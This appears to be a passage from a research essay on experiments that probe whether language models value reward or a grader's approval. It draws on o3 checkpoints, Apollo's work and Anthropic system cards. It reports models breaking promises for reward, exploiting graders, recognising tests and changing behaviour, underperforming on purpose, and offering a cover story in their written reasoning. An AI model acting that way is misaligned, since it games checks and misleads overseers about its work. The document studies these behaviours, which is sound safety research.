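### Pleasing a grader and valuing the reward signal

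The models in these experiments had never earned reward for acting on their new beliefs, so in that respect the test resembles an untried opportunity. But reinforcement learning had rewarded them many times for satisfying graders, and that same habit could explain why they wrote single quotes to suit an invented preference, as with the note about odd numbers. In the robot example, this would be like the robot learning a new preference of a supervisor it has been pleasing for years.

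Pleasing a grader is also different from tampering with it. Suppose one robot wants to tidy the way the family likes, a second wants the supervisor to approve of its work, and a third wants the reward signal to be high. When they learn that the supervisor likes bottles neck up and the family likes them neck down, the second and third robots both turn their bottles neck up. When the supervisor leaves the button on a low table, only the third has a reason to press it, because a press by the robot doesn't mean that the supervisor approves of anything. A model can pursue the supervisor's approval, which correlates with reward, without valuing the reward signal.

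Some invented numbers show how much a large gap should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks that a model has a 10% chance of valuing the reward signal, a 30% chance of valuing the grader's approval and a 60% chance of valuing neither. Suppose also that models of the first two kinds show a large gap 90% of the time, and models of the third kind 10% of the time. After a large gap, the chance that the model values the reward signal is

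$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.21$$

and the chance that it values approval is about 64%. If there is no large gap, the chance that it values the reward signal falls to about 2%. In these examples, a large gap is much weaker evidence of valuing reward than a button press would be. A small gap counts more heavily against valuing reward, but only if the model recalls the new belief during the task and thinks a grader is scoring it.

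The coding-style results also don't measure how much a model would sacrifice to please the grader. The program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so even a very slight preference for pleasing the grader could determine the choice every time. A gap of 86 points measures how reliably the grader's preference determines such a choice, and a model could have that gap without being willing to leave a single task undone to please the grader.

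The promise-breaking test comes closer to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The 87% figure doesn't show that choice, because the model expected that breaking its promise would both finish the task and earn reward. In the other condition, the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished. It could finish the task only by breaking its promise, and it did so only 9% of the time, so it usually gave up the task when it believed the grader would reward it for doing so. A model might also keep a promise because it values honesty, but the same checkpoint broke most of its promises when it held the opposite belief. Even so, the model was doing what it thought the grader was there to reward, not tampering with the grader.

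Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include seeking either approval or the reward signal, and suggest that in the extreme case a reward-seeking model may try to take control of the reward process. Their results on Redwood's models show the reverse connection, in which training that rewarded the models for editing tests, a form of tampering, also made them follow the grader's harmless preferences more closely. None of these experiments tested whether a model that has only ever followed its grader's preferences would tamper when it first had the chance.

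The same technique could be adapted to test whether a model wants the grader's approval or the recorded score. One copy's documents might describe a fault in the scoring software that records full marks for any submission containing a certain file, even if the program is missing, and say that the grader considers such submissions worthless. The other copy's documents would be the same except for the file's name. Both copies should submit a working program if the model wants the grader's approval, but if it wants the recorded score, each should skip the program and submit the file it believes triggers the fault. The researchers would have to check that neither file ever earned reward in training and that the model could recall the fault while working. They would also need a control set of documents about a file that has no effect on the score. No one seems to have run this version.

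## Finding out why a model took or refused the opportunity

If the model in the experiment with the faulty scoring software writes a working program and leaves the file alone, it may care more about the task than the score, or it may want the score but suspect that the fault is bait. If it submits the file instead, it may want a high score for its own sake, want something that a high score protects, or think the researchers hope it will find the trick. Researchers need evidence beyond the choice itself to tell these motives apart.

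### When the model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues give three hand-picked examples of models that noticed they were being tested for reward-seeking. One model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. Another decides that a stated grader preference is a trap and follows OpenAI's leadership instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between the grader and users as a test and submits code in the style the users prefer.

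The model that sides with users to please graders is seeking reward, but a researcher who counts only its answers would record it as loyal to users. The tidying robot could mislead its experimenter in the same way. Suppose a card on the wall says that the supervisor gives a point for putting cushions on the sofa. The robot thinks there is a probability $s$ that the card is bait, in which case a hidden observer gives the point to robots that ignore it. Following the card then earns $1-s$ points on average, and ignoring it earns $s$. A robot that wants only points will ignore the card whenever $s$ is above one half, just like a robot that doesn't care about points. If further training makes the robot better at spotting bait, it will follow fewer cards and seem to be losing interest in reward, even though its aim hasn't changed.

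In the withheld-button trial, a refusal is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, just as it is if the model doesn't know about the button. With the earlier invented press rates of 90% and 5%, a model that wants reward but suspects a test in 80% of trials presses in only 22% of all trials. A refusal then lowers an observer's belief that the model wants reward only from 50% to 45%.

Recognising a test can also make a model take an opportunity it doesn't want. In the comments under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, Schoen reports that the late o3 checkpoint often talked itself into misaligned actions by reasoning that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model that only wanted to please its developer could take the opportunity for that reason. Schoen also describes the model reasoning through several layers about what the testers want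 it to think they want, until almost any interpretation fits.

Commenters in the same thread discuss why the released o3 followed the note about odd numbers less often than the late checkpoint. One guessed that OpenAI's safety training had mostly given the model the right reasons for ignoring the note. Schoen thinks the model had partly learned which environments were traps, because it discusses alignment tests explicitly and at length in its reasoning. Schoen would bet on this but had not yet checked it by altering the reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

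Even when researchers train a belief into a model's weights instead of stating it in the prompt, the model may still reason about whether the task is a test. In another hand-picked transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint recalls the invented fact that leadership treats a broken promise as a failure. It reasons that if the environment is testing for this, it should admit that it can't do the job. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail, and concludes that this can't be such a test. It makes the promise and breaks it. Its choice depended on both the trained belief and its guess about what the environment was scoring.

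### What a model may mean when it writes about reward

A transcript in which a model says it is choosing an action to get higher reward doesn't settle what its motive is. Turner lists four ways to read such a statement. The model may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AIs reason about reward. It may want reward because that helps it achieve something else. Or it may value reward for its own sake, the possibility Turner's original essay argued against.

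Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains several statements by the model that are hard to classify. The model made them early in its reinforcement learning, on tasks that did not mention grading. In one task, a business wants a promotional post with no hashtags in the body. The model lists what "the grader" probably checks, and the hashtag rules on its list are the user's own. "Grader" could be a loose word for whoever looks at the result, and the model would probably have written the same post if it had thought only about the user.

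In another case, a user asks the model to schedule a lesson for a date that has already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model guesses that the grader's computer has its clock set to an earlier one. Loose wording doesn't explain this well, because the model imagines a particular machine that is neither its own nor the user's. Turner's other three readings still fit. Anthropic found these cases concerning because they suggest that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic found no clear instances of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also behaved better overall than earlier models.

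Researchers can rule out some explanations for why a model writes about reward by changing its situation or its training data. If the model uses "reward" loosely to mean doing the task well, it should still do the task well when it is told that this will lower its score. If it is repeating a pattern from its training data, a model trained on different text about AI should write about reward less often. Neither result would show whether a model that does value reward values it for its own sake.

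A written reason may also not affect what the model does. Apollo's researchers suggest editing the reasoning, for example by inserting a sentence in which the model recalls what the grader prefers, and then letting it continue. This takes fewer resources than finetuning on millions of words of invented documents. In the button trial, a researcher could instead delete the sentence about reward just before the model acts. If the model still presses the button as often, that sentence probably wasn't the cause. But editing the text can't rule out that the model decided before writing the sentence, or without writing anything.

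### Reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal when the model treats reward or approval as an end in itself, and instrumental when the model pursues approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The difference matters most once graders lose their power over the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to keep seeking their approval and can pursue its other objective instead.

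In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, Schoen and another commenter disagree about which kind of model the late o3 checkpoint was. The other commenter thinks that only a model with something close to a desire for reward in the current episode would follow the note about odd numbers. On this view, the test is partly an honesty test. A model that follows the note gains almost nothing and reveals its misalignment, which developers can then train away. The commenter thinks following the note would be a really bad idea for a coherent schemer, a model that behaves well in order to gain power later.

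Some people had told Schoen they found the results less worrying because the model seemed to want only reward in the episode. Schoen answers that "we can't tell what it is". The model had so far been through only capabilities training, which had put little pressure on it to seem aligned, so it had no particular reason to treat following the note as a damaging confession. It often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developer intended it to follow the note.

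Schoen also doubts that a model loses much in practice by making such a confession. OpenAI's released o3 model still cheats for reward in ordinary use. A model with longer-term aims could correctly conclude that misbehaving on a toy problem would not lead its developer to do the expensive retraining that would change those aims. The commenter concedes that the model's reasoning is messy, but still sees the test as something like an honesty test. The commenter also thinks that developers can at least partly address the causes of the problem through training, while Schoen worries that whatever remains will be harder to detect.

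Much of this dispute depends on how often a model with longer-term aims would take such a small reward. Suppose an observer thinks 20% of reward-seeking models have longer-term aims, and that the others follow the note 60% of the time. If models with longer-term aims follow it only 5% of the time, as the commenter's view suggests, then seeing a model follow it lowers the probability that the model has such aims from 20% to about 2%. If they follow it 40% of the time, because they expect no consequences, the probability falls only to about 14%. Nobody has measured this rate, and it probably depends on what the model knows about how its developer responds to misbehaviour.

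Schoen doesn't think the late checkpoint was coherently and covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. Apollo's researchers think current reward-seeking is probably closer to terminal (seeking reward for its own sake) than instrumental (seeking reward to serve another goal), and that there is likely a continuous range between the two.

Their proposed control, which changes what a model believes about graders' power over its long-term goals, would show where a model falls in that range. Combined with the contrastive method, it would give researchers two gaps in log-odds to compare:

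$$\text{gap}_{\text{power}} - \text{gap}_{\text{no power}}$$

In an invented example, copies of a model that believe graders have this power use comprehensions in 80% of answers when the grader prefers them and 20% when the grader prefers for-loops, a gap of about 2.8 in log-odds. Among copies that believe graders lack it, the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of about 0.8. The gap is around 70% smaller, which suggests that the model mostly wanted approval as a means to something else. If the gap had stayed at 2.8, that would suggest the model was a terminal reward-seeker.

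The documents would have to say that graders still score every answer. Otherwise a terminal reward-seeker might also stop, because it would think no approval was left to win. Models can also draw the wrong conclusion from documents about consequences. Apollo's researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose capabilities through "unlearning" if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. In some of its reasoning, the model believed that the unlearning had already happened, and it did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

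Schoen raises a possibility that would be harder for this test to detect. A model might have started pleasing graders to protect a longer-term aim and then, because this worked so well in training, come to do it without thinking about the aim each time. Telling such a model that graders have lost their power might not change what it does in a coding task. The test would then classify pleasing graders as the model's terminal goal, even if the model would return to its original aim if that aim came to mind.

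### Looking for the grader in the model's internals

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8 with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short English descriptions. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random points in each. Another Claude model judged whether the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader.

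They found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the episodes even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, they found exploitative awareness, meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. This 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt did mention grading, where such awareness may be harmless or unsurprising.

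Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates. A rough calculation, which assumes that one positive judgement is enough to flag an episode and that errors at different points are independent, shows how much errors could affect the rate. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%, of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. But if the model thought about the grader at 1% of the points in an episode, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. Other experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness is not just an artifact of the tool, and it thinks the true rate could be higher than 5%.

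A model can also be aware of a grader without valuing reward, just as a student can know that an exam will be marked and still care mainly about the subject. To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports an experiment of this kind on another version of the model. The researchers compared the model's activations on a sentence saying the assistant is writing code with its activations on similar sentences adding that someone will grade the code, or that the assistant is exploiting its judge. The differences gave them patterns associated with grader awareness. They weakened these patterns, a technique called steering, while the model worked on coding tasks from training in which it could raise its reward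 by exploiting a model-based grader. As a control, they used a pattern from two sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

When steered against grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less of the reward that depends on how it behaves, and the most specific of the three patterns caused the largest drop. The content of its solutions changed little. Anthropic did not see any egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, but says the experiment gives no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit graders in general. Testing that would require strengthening the awareness and looking for more exploitation.

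Compared with the 5% figure, this is better evidence that thoughts of a grader affect what a model does, but several motives would produce the same result. Suppose the tidying robot has learned to hold each bottle up to the supervisor's window before dropping it in the bin. The experimenter weakens the robot's representation of the supervisor, and the robot stops holding up bottles. It may have wanted approval, either for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification. Or it may have had no aim concerning the supervisor, only a habit triggered by thinking of the supervisor.

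A model's behavior also depends on its setting. Anthropic found much less grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model than in the training tasks. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have encouraged the habits. A model that leaves a reward button alone in a realistic office scenario might therefore press it in a setting that looks like its training.

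When a model's written reasoning is ambiguous, its activations can sometimes help explain its choice. In one training task, Claude Mythos 5 found the finished solution in the project's history and used it, presenting this in its written reasoning as ordinary engineering. A tool that describes activations in English produced descriptions that referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader, which suggests the written reason was a cover story. However, Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates the situation with an idea, not that it is acting on it.

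Steering can also help researchers find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic weakened three patterns related to being tested or observed in an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, then ran it through 200 simulated scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, including deception that nobody had asked for and cooperation with misuse. Power-seeking and self-preservation, which had been close to zero, stayed rare. Steering with unrelated patterns also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less, and steering made the model's output worse overall. So recognising the test probably explains some of the good behaviour, but some of the increase in misaligned behaviour came from the disruption caused by steering.

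Researchers could use the same technique on a model that has refused a reward button. Suppose they weaken its awareness of being tested, and it starts pressing the reward button but not the sham. If weakening unrelated patterns has no such effect, the model probably refused because it recognised the test. For a model that does press, they could separately weaken its representations of reward and of being retrained. A model that wants reward as an end should press less when its representation of reward is weakened, but keep pressing when its representation of retraining is. One that presses to avoid modification should press less in both cases. Researchers would have to show that each pattern represents what they think it does, which may be difficult when the ideas are so closely related. The model must also never have used the button before, because weakening its representation of reward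 would also stop a habit of pressing triggered by the thought of reward.
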